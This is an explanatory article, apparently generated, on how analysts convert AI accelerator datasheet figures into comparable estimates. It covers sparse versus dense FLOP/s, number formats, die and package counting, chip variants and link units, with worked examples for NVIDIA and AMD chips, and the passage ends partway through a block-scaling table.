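# How AI chip specifications are turned into comparable performance estimates and forecasts

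## What the numbers on a chip's datasheet mean

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or sold for machine learning. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA and AMD and tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. For most chips, the maker publishes a one- or two-page datasheet that lists how many arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, how much memory it has, how fast data moves in and out, and how much power it draws. Analysts use these figures to compare chips, fit trends, estimate countries' total computing power, and forecast future chips.

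A forecaster comparing two chips needs figures that count operations the same way. For arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA lists two figures for the A100, its 2020 GPU, 312 and 624 trillion operations per second. For the H100, the successor it announced in 2022, NVIDIA lists only 1,979 trillion, with an asterisk. The asterisk marks a sparse figure, which credits the chip for skipping zeros in a fixed pattern. The A100's 312 trillion is a dense figure, which counts every multiplication as done. The ratio between the two chips' dense figures is 3.2, but dividing the H100's sparse figure by the A100's dense one gives 6.3. Using the largest number on the H100 datasheet, 3,958 trillion for 8-bit arithmetic, and dividing by the same 312 trillion gives 12.7.

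### Counting operations

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Chipmakers write TFLOPS for trillions of FLOP/s and TOPS for trillions of integer operations per second.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The share is 99.8% in one layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, according to a figure that Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues cite in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). Each entry in the product of two matrices is a running total: multiply a pair of numbers, add the result to the total, move to the next pair. Hardware does the multiplication and the addition together in a single step, the multiply-add. (Documents often write FMA, for fused multiply-add. "Fused" means that the chip rounds once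 at the end instead of after each half.)

By convention, one multiply-add counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MNK multiply-adds, or 2MNK FLOP. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices therefore takes about 137 billion FLOP, which an H100 running at its peak dense 16-bit rate would finish in 0.14 milliseconds.

Architecture papers switch between counting multiply-adds and counting individual operations, sometimes within a sentence. NVIDIA's (2020) article on the A100's design gives one block's 64-bit rate as 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, then restates it as 128 operations. For the older V100, *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018) gives 40,960 multiply-adds per cycle, "i.e., 81,920 floating-point operations". A forecaster who treats a multiply-add as one floating-point operation will understate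 the chip's FLOP/s by half.

### Number formats

A chip's speed also depends on how it stores each number. A floating-point format divides its bits between a sign, an exponent, which sets the range of sizes it can represent, and a mantissa, which sets the precision. Integer formats have no exponent. The main formats, with the dense peaks of both chips in trillions of operations per second, are these:

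| Format | Bits | Exponent / mantissa bits | A100 | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 / 52 | 19.5 | 67 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 / 23 | 19.5 | 67 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 / 10 | 156 | 495 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 / 10 | 312 | 989 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 / 7 | 312 | 989 |
| FP8 | 8 | 4 / 3 or 5 / 2 | none | 1,979 |
| INT8 | 8 | integer | 624 | 1,979 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 / 1 | none | none |

("SXM" is the H100 module for dense servers. NVIDIA also sells the chip on a plug-in card, with lower figures.)

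As a rule of thumb, each step to a narrower format from TF32 downwards doubles the rate. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need smaller multiplier circuits, so more circuits fit on the same area of silicon. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's B300 runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8.

The narrower formats have less range and precision. FP4 has only sixteen bit patterns, so practical versions such as NVIDIA's NVFP4 attach a shared scaling factor to each block of numbers. NVIDIA added FP4 with the Blackwell generation in 2024, which is why neither chip above has a figure for it. Which row of the table is worth comparing depends on whether developers can train a model in 8 or 4 bits without damaging it.

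TF32 is less precise than its name suggests. Programs give the chip 32-bit numbers, but it multiplies them with only 10 bits of mantissa, the same precision as FP16. An A100 runs at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 156 trillion in TF32, so either figure may be reported as its "32-bit" speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues deliberately treat the two formats as one, while Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public dataset of AI hardware, lists them in separate columns. As a result, "FP32" trend lines from the two sources will not match.

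### Why tensor cores have their own figures

The 156 figure is higher than the 19.5 figure mostly because it is for a different kind of circuit. An NVIDIA GPU consists of many copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). Each SM contains general-purpose units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, and a few tensor cores, which only multiply two small matrices and add the result to a third. AMD's equivalent of the tensor core is the Matrix Core.

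A CUDA core does one multiply-add per clock cycle. Each of the first tensor cores, in the V100 of 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices per cycle, which takes 64 multiply-adds. This is efficient because inputs are reused. The two matrices hold 32 numbers, and each number is used in four multiplications, whereas a general-purpose unit has to fetch fresh inputs for every step. One instruction also starts the whole block of work. For each SM in the H100, Pedersen and colleagues count 4,096 FP16 operations per cycle on the tensor cores and 256 FP32 operations per cycle on the CUDA cores.

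That factor of 16 reflects differences in both number format and circuits. When both use FP16, the A100's general-purpose units reach 78 trillion FLOP/s and its tensor cores reach 312 trillion, so the matrix circuits alone give a fourfold speedup.

A chip's general-purpose and tensor figures cannot be added together to get a higher total. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the tensor figure wherever a chip has one, which seems right for AI work because almost all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Chips from before 2017 have only the general-purpose figure, so any long trend switches from one kind of circuit to the other partway through.

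### Deriving peak throughput

Peak throughput is the number of operations per second a chip could do if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. Nobody measures it. It is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{peak} = \text{units} \times \text{operations per cycle per unit} \times \text{clock speed}$$

For the A100, NVIDIA's architecture article gives 108 SMs. Each has four tensor cores, and each tensor core does 256 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle. That makes 1,024 multiply-adds, or 2,048 operations, per SM. The boost clock, the highest speed at which the chip runs, is 1,410 MHz:

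$$108 \times 2{,}048 \times 1.41 \times 10^{9} \approx 312 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

This matches the datasheet. The H100 takes more care. The preliminary edition of the H100 white paper, in which NVIDIA described the chip before it shipped, gives 132 SMs for the SXM version and tensor cores with twice the A100's rate per SM, hence 4,096 operations per cycle. But it leaves the clock as "Not Finalized" and rounds the peak to 1,000 trillion. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, supply the missing number:

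$$132 \times 4{,}096 \times 1.83 \times 10^{9} \approx 989 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The H100 has two maximum clocks. Most of the SM can run at 1,980 MHz, but tensor cores working in FP16, FP8 and similar formats can only reach 1,830 MHz. Anyone who uses a listed boost clock of 1,980 MHz to calculate peak tensor-core throughput will get 1,070 trillion FLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

Using other clock speeds causes larger errors. The technical note *peak flops* describes how supercomputer builders have chosen the clock speed when reporting theoretical peaks. For the A100, NVIDIA has used the speed the chip can sustain on the benchmark, 1,305 MHz, and HPE/Cray has used the guaranteed base speed, 1,095 MHz. In the formula for FP16, these speeds give 289 and 242 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 312 on the datasheet. A lower theoretical peak also makes the system look more efficient, because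 measured performance is a larger share of it.

Chips spend much of their time below the boost clock. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, heat and power limits held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz. At that speed, the chip could perform at most about 731 trillion FLOP/s, even with every tensor core busy. Datasheet peaks are upper limits, but they are still useful for comparing chips because makers calculate them in much the same way across generations.

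The formula also shows where the gain between chip generations comes from. From the A100 to the H100, the number of SMs rose by a factor of 1.22, the work per SM per cycle doubled, and the clock speed rose by a factor of 1.30, for a combined factor of 3.2. In its white paper, NVIDIA claims a factor of roughly 6 because it also counts the doubling from switching from FP16 on the A100 to FP8 on the H100. The larger figure fairly describes what a customer gains if the model still works well in FP8, but it is double the hardware improvement at a fixed format.

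Chips that share a name can have different peak speeds, so a news report that mentions only "an A100" or "an H100" doesn't quite identify the peak. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) lists a dense 16-bit peak of 835 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 NVL, which is lower than the SXM version's. Both versions have 132 SMs, so the formula implies that the NVL's clock must be about 1,544 MHz. A custom version can also be faster than the standard one. According to *LEONARDO* (2023), the Italian supercomputer Leonardo uses a custom A100 with 124 SMs at 1,395 MHz, which works out to 354 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, 14% above the standard A100.

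Checking a chip's published peak against its SM count, operations per cycle and clock speed is less reliable for recent chips, because NVIDIA has published less detail about Blackwell than about earlier generations. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some of their values. Pedersen and colleagues found no public tensor-core clock for the GB200, so they used the general clock, 2,062 MHz. With 148 SMs each performing 8,192 operations per cycle, this gives the published peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. The match supports these inputs only if none of them was worked out from that peak.

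### Dies, packages, memory and links

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished unit, which may hold several dies together with memory. The H100 package has one 814 mm² compute die with stacks of memory beside it. The full die design has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), of which the SXM product uses 132. Switching off some SMs lets a maker sell chips that have small defects. Counting SMs from a diagram of the full die would overstate the SXM product's count by 9%.

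Analysts can overcount chips when a package contains several compute dies. AMD's MI250 has two, and the operating system lists them as two GPUs. *Performance and Power* (2024), a benchmarking paper, gives 362.1 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 for the pair. An analyst who multiplies this figure by the number of GPUs listed in a system's software will get twice the correct total.

Memory capacity is how many bytes the chip's main memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between that memory and the arithmetic units. Bandwidth is the width of the memory connection multiplied by the number of transfers per second. The A100's connection is 5,120 bits (640 bytes) wide and transfers data twice per cycle of a 1,215 MHz clock, so its bandwidth is 640 × 2 × 1.215 billion bytes per second, which the datasheet lists as 1,555 GB/s.

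Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and manufacturers report it in different ways. Each of the A100's 12 NVLink connections, which are NVIDIA's own links between chips, carries 25 GB/s in each direction. The advertised 600 GB/s is the sum over all links and both directions. Makers of networks that join separate servers quote bits per second instead of bytes. Epoch AI's dataset entry for the A100 lists 600 billion bytes per second inside a server and 200 billion bits per second between servers. A reader who misses the change of unit would calculate a ratio of 3 between the two, when it is actually 24, or 12 if NVLink bandwidth is counted in one direction only, as network speeds usually are.

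A scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by the fastest interconnect, which lets them work almost like a single chip. In a standard H100 server, the domain contains eight GPUs, and any two can communicate at the full 900 GB/s. Data usually travels between servers over slower networks such as InfiniBand.

Rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove. Epoch AI defines it as the maximum sustainable draw. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that TDP is often about two-thirds of peak draw, and both can be true if the peaks are short. A rating may cover a chip, a card or a whole system, so *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2022) labels every power figure as one of the three.

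With the definitions settled, the forecaster's two datasheets give five different answers:

| | A100 SXM, 40 GB | H100 SXM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 3.2 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 40 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,555 | 3,350 | 2.2 |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 1.5 |
| Rated power (W) | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |

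The H100's advantage over the A100 in memory capacity and bandwidth depends on the version of the A100. Compared with NVIDIA's 80 GB version, which has 2,039 GB/s of bandwidth, the H100 has no more memory and only 1.6 times the bandwidth.

### Which ratio to use

People compare chips mainly to estimate capacity for training models, to estimate capacity for running them, or to regulate. The right way to convert datasheet numbers into comparable estimates depends on the purpose.

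Training consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so a chip's peak dense throughput in the number format used for training is a sensible starting point for estimating training performance. Interconnect bandwidth is the next concern once a job spans thousands of chips.

Running a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, and arithmetic tends to limit speed. In decode, it produces the output one token (a word or part of one) at a time and must read the model's weights from memory at each step, so memory bandwidth tends to limit speed unless the chip serves many requests together. The roofline model calculates which limit applies. For decode with a single user, an H100's advantage over an 80 GB A100 is closer to the 1.6-fold difference in their memory bandwidth than to the 3.2-fold difference in their peak arithmetic speed.

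A regulator needs a number that anyone can calculate from published specifications without having to agree on a workload. US export controls use total processing performance, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the number format. They have also used interconnect bandwidth.

Whether an estimate is for training or running models affects figures for the whole industry as well as for single chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page put one year's growth in the world's computing capacity at 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations and 4.6-fold when measured by the capacity to run AI agents. The second measure includes memory and communication between chips.

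## Putting datasheets on the same footing

An analyst comparing headline figures from two datasheets may need to make five corrections, each with its own correction factor: removing any credit for skipped zeros, checking how many chips each figure covers, identifying the exact chip variant, stating link speeds in one direction and in the same unit, and checking for conditions attached to the number.

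| Step | Typical sign | Multiply the headline by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparsity | "With sparsity", "effective" | 0.5 |
| 2. Unit of count | Superchip, pair of cards, rack, die | 1 ÷ number of packages covered; 2 if the figure is for one die of a two-die package |
| 3. Variant | SXM, PCIe, NVL, GB200 | 0.76 from H100 SXM to PCIe; 0.84 from H100 SXM to NVL; 0.91 from GB200 to B200 |
| 4. Links | "Bidirectional", Gbit/s | 0.5 for one direction; 0.125 for bits to bytes |
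| 5. Conditions | "Inference", "training", "emulation" | No general factor; 0.7 for Rubin's 4-bit inference figure |

Rubin is the GPU generation after Blackwell, and NVIDIA is now producing it in volume. The factors multiply, so their order doesn't affect the result. Following the steps in order mainly keeps the analyst from making the same correction twice.

### Removing sparsity

A sparse figure depends on a fixed pattern of zeros called structured sparsity. In every group of four neighbouring weights (the numbers a model learns during training), at least two must be zero. The chip stores the other two, each with a two-bit tag that records its place in the group. When a tensor core multiplies the weights by their inputs, it uses the tags to pick out the two inputs it needs.

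Suppose the four weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, and the inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 1. The full sum takes four multiply-adds, or eight operations. The chip does only two multiply-adds, 0.9 × 3 and −0.4 × 1, and gets the same answer, 2.3. The maker still counts eight operations, so the tensor core's rating doubles even though it does no more actual arithmetic per second than before. This is how the A100's rating goes from 312 trillion to 624 trillion operations per second. In a developer article on the A100, NVIDIA calls the higher figure "effective" TFLOPS.

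The rigid pattern keeps the hardware simple because every group contains the same amount of work, so no arithmetic unit has to wait for another. It also reduces the storage for each group of four 16-bit weights from 64 bits to 36, which holds the two remaining weights and their tags.

Makers disclose sparsity in different ways. In an older H100 datasheet, NVIDIA marks figures that assume sparsity with an asterisk and adds the footnote "Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity". For the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, Lenovo Press lists 16-bit peaks of 990 trillion operations per second without sparsity and 1,979 trillion with it. AMD's datasheet for the MI355X, its 2025 GPU, has a separate column for sparse peaks.

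Articles about chips often omit these labels. The table in Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts* lists 5.03 PFLOPS (thousands of trillions of operations per second) for the MI355X in FP16. This is AMD's sparse figure, but the row doesn't mention sparsity. A later table, in Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, gives the MI355X's dense figure for 16-bit formats but its sparse figure, 10 PFLOPS, for 8-bit. Beside that is the dense 8-bit figure for the MI455X, AMD's 2026 GPU, which is 20.13 PFLOPS. A reader would conclude that 8-bit speed doubled between the two chips, when on dense figures it quadrupled.

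A ratio between two sparse figures needs no correction, because the doubling cancels out.

A model runs at the sparse speed only if half of its weights are zero in the required pattern. Developers usually create this pattern by pruning a trained model, then train it further to recover lost accuracy. The pattern doesn't speed up the part of a transformer that multiplies two matrices computed at run time, since neither can be pruned in advance.

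The dense figure is the safer default, though evidence on whether developers use structured sparsity in large language models is thin and mostly indirect. For the MI355X, AMD gave sparse peaks for 16-, 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats. For the MI455X, it gives them only for 16-bit formats and 8-bit integers, not for the FP8 and FP4 figures it advertises most, which would be odd if customers relied on sparsity. NVIDIA also used dense 4-bit arithmetic for its older B200 when it projected how fast the B200 and Rubin would serve Kimi K2 Thinking, a large language model. This is weaker evidence, because NVIDIA had a reason to make the older chip look slow.

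### Deciding what counts as one chip

The package is the most useful unit because it is what customers buy and what most specifications describe. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin packages each contain two compute dies, and in 2025 the company began counting each die as a GPU. When chief executive Jensen Huang gave a total of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, Epoch AI took this to mean 3 million packages.

The same practice changed the names of racks. NVIDIA first called its Rubin rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, for its 144 dies. In January 2026 it returned to counting packages and renamed the rack the Vera Rubin NVL72, for its 72 packages. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* notes that the NVL144 uses the same rack design as the Blackwell NVL72, so the higher number did not mean twice as many packages.

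NVIDIA lists 3,600 PFLOPS of 4-bit inference for the whole Rubin rack. Dividing by 72 gives the correct headline figure for one package, 50 PFLOPS. Dividing by 144 mistakenly gives 25, and so does halving the 50 to remove sparsity. The matching results could seem to confirm that 25 is right, but the package's dense rate is 35 PFLOPS.

The factor will not always be two. NVIDIA plans four compute dies per package for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. AMD's MI455X has eight, along with four other dies and 12 stacks of memory. AMD counts the whole package as one GPU, but its owner can divide it into up to eight partitions, so an inventory that counts partitions could overstate the number of GPUs eightfold. NVIDIA's Rubin specifications also list the total number of NVIDIA and memory chips, which is 12 for one GPU and 1,296 for the rack.

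Some headline figures cover more than one package. NVIDIA's "Vera Rubin Superchip" consists of two Rubin GPUs and one CPU, so its 100 PFLOPS is twice the 50 PFLOPS of a single GPU. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, NVIDIA showed a diagram of the Rubin die next to a figure of 2 zettaFLOPS (2 million PFLOPS). As ServeTheHome pointed out, that figure is for a 100-megawatt site. NVIDIA puts 40,000 GPUs in such a site, which works out to the same 50 PFLOPS per GPU.

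Dividing a rack or site total by the number of GPU packages is a good way to check it. For the same site, NVIDIA lists 160,000 PFLOPS in 16-bit formats, which comes to 4 PFLOPS per GPU and matches the GPU's specification. Memory totals match less exactly because NVIDIA rounds them. The site's 12 petabytes comes to 300 GB per GPU, but each GPU has 288 GB.

### Identifying the variant

NVIDIA has sold the H100 in several forms, and no single factor converts every specification from one to another:

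| | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 756 | 835 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Maximum power (W) | 700 | 350 | 400 |

The PCIe version is a plug-in card with 76% of the SXM's peak throughput and 60% of its memory bandwidth. The NVL is also a card. It has more memory bandwidth than the SXM but lower peak throughput, so either one could be faster, depending on the workload.

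Chip variants with the same listed peak can still perform differently. NVIDIA lists 312 trillion operations per second for both 80 GB versions of the A100, the PCIe card and the SXM module, because they share a maximum clock speed. The card will probably run more slowly on long jobs, since its power limit is 300 W, compared with 400 W for the module, which leaves it less power to sustain that speed. Both versions also list 600 GB/s for NVLink, but the card's figure is for a bridge that connects only two cards.

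A Blackwell GPU's rated performance depends on the system it is used in. NVIDIA sells B200 GPUs for standard eight-GPU servers and in GB200 systems, which pair every two GPUs with an NVIDIA CPU. Epoch AI reports that GB200 and GB300 systems have a 10% higher FLOP/s rating per GPU than standalone B200s and B300s.

We can roughly check that 10% against NVIDIA's Rubin marketing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Rubin's 35 PFLOPS for 4-bit training is 3.5 times Blackwell's, which implies 10 PFLOPS for the GB200. In its June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA describes the same Rubin rate as four times that of a B200 server, which implies about 8.8 PFLOPS per B200. The GB200 figure is 14% higher, which is close enough to 10% given that "four times" is a round number.

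When a report gives only the name "Blackwell", the GB200 or GB300 rating is the better guess, because NVIDIA sells most Blackwell GPUs in 72-GPU racks, according to Epoch AI.

Rubin's variants now differ in memory as well. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA lowered the chip's bandwidth figures in October 2026. The cut was larger for the eight-GPU server than for the rack. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives the server's new totals as 2 TB of memory and 130 TB/s of bandwidth. That is about 250 GB and 16.3 TB/s per GPU, compared with 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s in the rack.

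### Putting link speeds in one direction and one unit

The MI455X shows how to get from network makers' one-way figures in bits to GPU makers' two-way figures in bytes. AMD gives it 36 links, each carrying 400 gigabits per second in each direction:

$$36 \times 400\ \text{Gbit/s} = 14{,}400\ \text{Gbit/s} = 1{,}800\ \text{GB/s each way}$$

Adding the two directions gives 3,600 GB/s, the 3.6 TB/s that AMD advertises. An 800 Gbit/s network card carries 100 GB/s in each direction, so its two-way bandwidth is 200 GB/s. Dividing by eight without adding the two directions would give half the correct two-way figure.

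Bandwidth can also be double-counted in rack totals. In AMD's Helios rack, 72 GPUs with 3.6 TB/s each have a total of about 260 TB/s. The rack's 12 switches have 21.6 TB/s each, which also comes to about 260 TB/s. Both totals describe the same cables from opposite ends, so adding them would count every cable twice.

Even a single chipmaker can publish different bandwidths for the same link. In the MI355X datasheet, AMD lists seven links at 144 GB/s each, then elsewhere gives 160 GB/s between each pair of GPUs. AMD's 2026 white paper on the MI455X lists the MI355X's links at 153 GB/s each, for a total of 1.07 TB/s. The highest per-link figure is 11% above the lowest, a difference small enough to ignore in most forecasts.

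### Checking for conditions

NVIDIA rates Rubin at 50 PFLOPS for inference and 35 PFLOPS for training, both in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. A footnote labels the inference figure sparse and the training figure dense, so the correct factor for converting Rubin's sparse rating to a dense one is 0.7. The usual factor of 0.5 would give 25 PFLOPS, which is 29% too low.

The higher rating depends on a feature NVIDIA calls "adaptive compression". The name suggests that the chip finds and drops values as it runs, instead of needing a developer to prune half the weights beforehand. If the chip's real arithmetic rate stays at 35 PFLOPS, reaching 50 would mean skipping 30% of the operations. NVIDIA describes the figure as "up to" 50 and has not published how often real models allow that much skipping.

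35 PFLOPS is the better figure for comparing chips because it does not depend on the contents of the model. A forecaster who cares only about inference could use a range of 35 to 50 PFLOPS for Rubin's peak.

The same datasheet lists 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second for Rubin's ordinary circuits and 400 trillion for 32-bit matrix multiplication. The higher figure relies on tensor cores emulating the 32-bit format. Tom's Hardware put it next to 315 trillion for the MI455X, which AMD lists without mentioning emulation. AMD's chip would be ahead if the comparison used NVIDIA's unemulated figure.

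Performance claims about whole systems depend on too many conditions to correct with a single factor. NVIDIA has marketed Blackwell as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, attributes this figure to a setup that favoured Blackwell. NVIDIA assumed a 4-bit model on Blackwell and an 8-bit model on the H200, chose a workload that benefits from Blackwell's larger network, and compared performance per chip although the H200 is cheaper. IFP estimates that the two chips' performance per dollar is nearly equal for many inference workloads, and that Blackwell's is up to five times as high for those that suit it best.

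### The cleaned table

The table below applies the five steps. Throughput is the dense figure for one package, in trillions of operations per second. Interconnect bandwidth covers the scale-up domain and adds both directions together. Figures marked ≈ are inferred from ratios or from other chips' specifications, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (TB/s) | Power (W) |
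|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM, 80 GB | 312 | 624 (INT8) | 1,248 (INT4) | 80 | 2.04 | 0.6 | 400 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 700 |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 700 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | ≈5,000 | ≈10,000 | ≈180 | ≈8 | 1.8 | – |
| GB300, per GPU | ≈2,500 | ≈5,000 | ≈15,000 | ≈280 | ≈8 | 1.8 | ≈1,400 |
| Rubin (NVL72) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 1,800 |
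| AMD MI355X | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.07 | 1,400 |
| AMD MI455X | 5,030 | 20,130 | 40,260 | 432 | 23.3 | 3.6 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | ≈750 | – | none | – | ≈3.2 | – | – |

The 8-bit column uses floating-point figures wherever a chip has them. This matters more now that makers no longer put much circuitry into integer arithmetic. Rubin does 17,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 but only 250 trillion in INT8, so using the INT8 figure would understate its 8-bit speed by a factor of 70.

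The two Blackwell rows are the least certain of the NVIDIA figures. The GB200's 8-bit rate comes from doubling its 16-bit rate. For the GB300, 3DTested gives gains of up to 3.3 times for Rubin, and dividing Rubin's 50 PFLOPS by 3.3 gives about 15 PFLOPS at 4-bit. IFP puts the B300's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, which gives 5 PFLOPS at 8-bit. The 3.3 is another mixed ratio because it compares a sparse Rubin figure with a dense Blackwell one. With dense figures for both, Rubin's 4-bit speed is 2.3 times the GB300's.

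Memory figures for Blackwell come from similar comparisons. NVIDIA says Rubin has 1.6 times the B200's memory, which implies 180 GB for the B200, and Epoch AI puts the B300 about 100 GB higher. If the B200's bandwidth is 8 TB/s per GPU, Rubin's original 22 TB/s would be 2.75 times as high, in line with NVIDIA's rounded claim of three times.

The power figures also have different bases. Rubin's 1,800 W is the per-GPU power NVIDIA assumed in performance projections for a four-GPU system. The GB300's figure is derived from 3DTested's estimate that Rubin draws 0.4 kW more than its predecessor. AMD's 1,400 W is a maximum for the whole board.

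The Ascend figures come from IFP, which says the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend chip. These figures describe only rated capacity. IFP thinks the gap is wider in practice because Huawei's software is more prone to faults.

Comparing dense figures reverses the order of the two newest chips. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists 40 PFLOPS in FP4 for the MI455X and 50 for Rubin, as does xpu.pub's comparison table. Those figures put AMD 20% behind, but on dense figures it is 15% ahead, at 40.3 PFLOPS to Rubin's 35. Rubin could regain the lead on models where its compression works well, but the headline figures alone aren't enough to tell.

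### A worked example

Comparing the H100 NVL with the A100 shows how several small differences between datasheets add up. The A100 datasheet lists 312 trillion operations per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, while an older NVIDIA datasheet for the H100 lists 7,916 trillion for the H100 NVL in FP8. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that the H100 NVL is about 25 times as fast.

| Correction | A100 | H100 NVL | Ratio |
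|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines as printed | 312 | 7,916 | 25.4 |
| Remove sparsity | 312 | 3,958 | 12.7 |
| Count one card | 312 | 1,979 | 6.3 |
| Use the NVL's current rating | 312 | 1,671 | 5.4 |
| Compare 8-bit with 8-bit | 624 | 1,671 | 2.7 |

The second correction, for specifications that cover more than one card, is the easiest to miss. NVIDIA first presented the H100 NVL as a pair of cards joined by a bridge, and Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* states in a footnote that the specifications cover both cards. NVIDIA's current page lists a single card with 94 GB of memory, although the description above the table still mentions 188 GB.

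The third correction accounts for the chip variant. The older, preliminary datasheet gave each H100 NVL card the same peak performance as an H100 SXM, but the current rating is 16% lower. The last correction compares both chips at 8-bit precision, using INT8 for the A100 because it doesn't support FP8.

The printed figures overstate the gain by a factor of 9.5, although each is correct under its own footnotes. The memory figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. The pair has 188 GB, which is 2.35 times the 80 GB of an A100, but one card has 94 GB, which is less than 1.2 times the A100's memory.

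Comparing two sparse figures avoids the error caused by sparsity, but not the one caused by a change of number format. AMD claimed a fourfold gain for the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X, based on 20 PFLOPS in FP4 and FP6. The previous chip, the MI325X, had 5.2 PFLOPS in FP8. Both figures are sparse, so the doubling from sparsity cancels out, and the ratio is 3.9. When FP8 figures are used for both chips, the ratio is 1.9.

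## Deciding which low-precision figures to count

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two in the fourfold gain AMD claimed for the MI350 series. Whether to count that factor depends on whether developers can do the same work in 4 bits. They mostly can when running models, but the evidence for training is recent and comes largely from NVIDIA.

### What narrower numbers gain and lose

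A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one mantissa with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. Including the leading 1 that floating-point formats don't store, the mantissa is 11 bits long in FP16, 4 in the more precise version of FP8, and 2 in FP4, so multiplying two mantissas takes 121, 16 and 4 one-bit products respectively.

Speed rises by less than this because the chip must also fetch the inputs, add the exponents and keep a running total in a wider format. If the tensor cores receive the same number of bits each cycle, halving the width of each number doubles how many numbers they receive. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists rates for one Blackwell SM of 4,096 multiply-adds per cycle in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. Each rate multiplied by its bit width equals 65,536. FP6 takes less memory than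 FP8 but runs at the same rate.

Chip designers choose whether halving the precision doubles the throughput. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) puts 4-bit arithmetic at four times the 16-bit rate on the GB200 but six times on the GB300.

Narrower formats lose range and accuracy. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Its largest value is 12 times its smallest positive one, compared with about 229,000 times for the more precise FP8 format. Rounding a number within FP4's normal range can change it by up to 20%, as when 5 becomes 4. The maximum is about 6% in that FP8 format and 0.05% in FP16.

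### Block scaling

Few of the values in a neural network fall between 0.5 and 6, so block-scaled formats divide each small group of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding, then multiply by it afterwards. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale as an FP8 number, so a scale can be 1.25 as well as 1 or 2. NVFP4 also applies one 32-bit scale to the whole matrix, which the example below leaves out.

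Suppose a block contains 7.5, 2.4, −1.2 and 0.2. The largest value should land on 6, the top of the FP4 range, so the ideal scale is 7.5 ÷ 6 = 1.25. NVFP4 can store that scale exactly, but MXFP4 has to use a power of two, and rounding up to 2 avoids overflow.

| Original | NVFP4 stores | NVFP4 returns | MXFP4 stores | MXFP4 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 4 | 8 |
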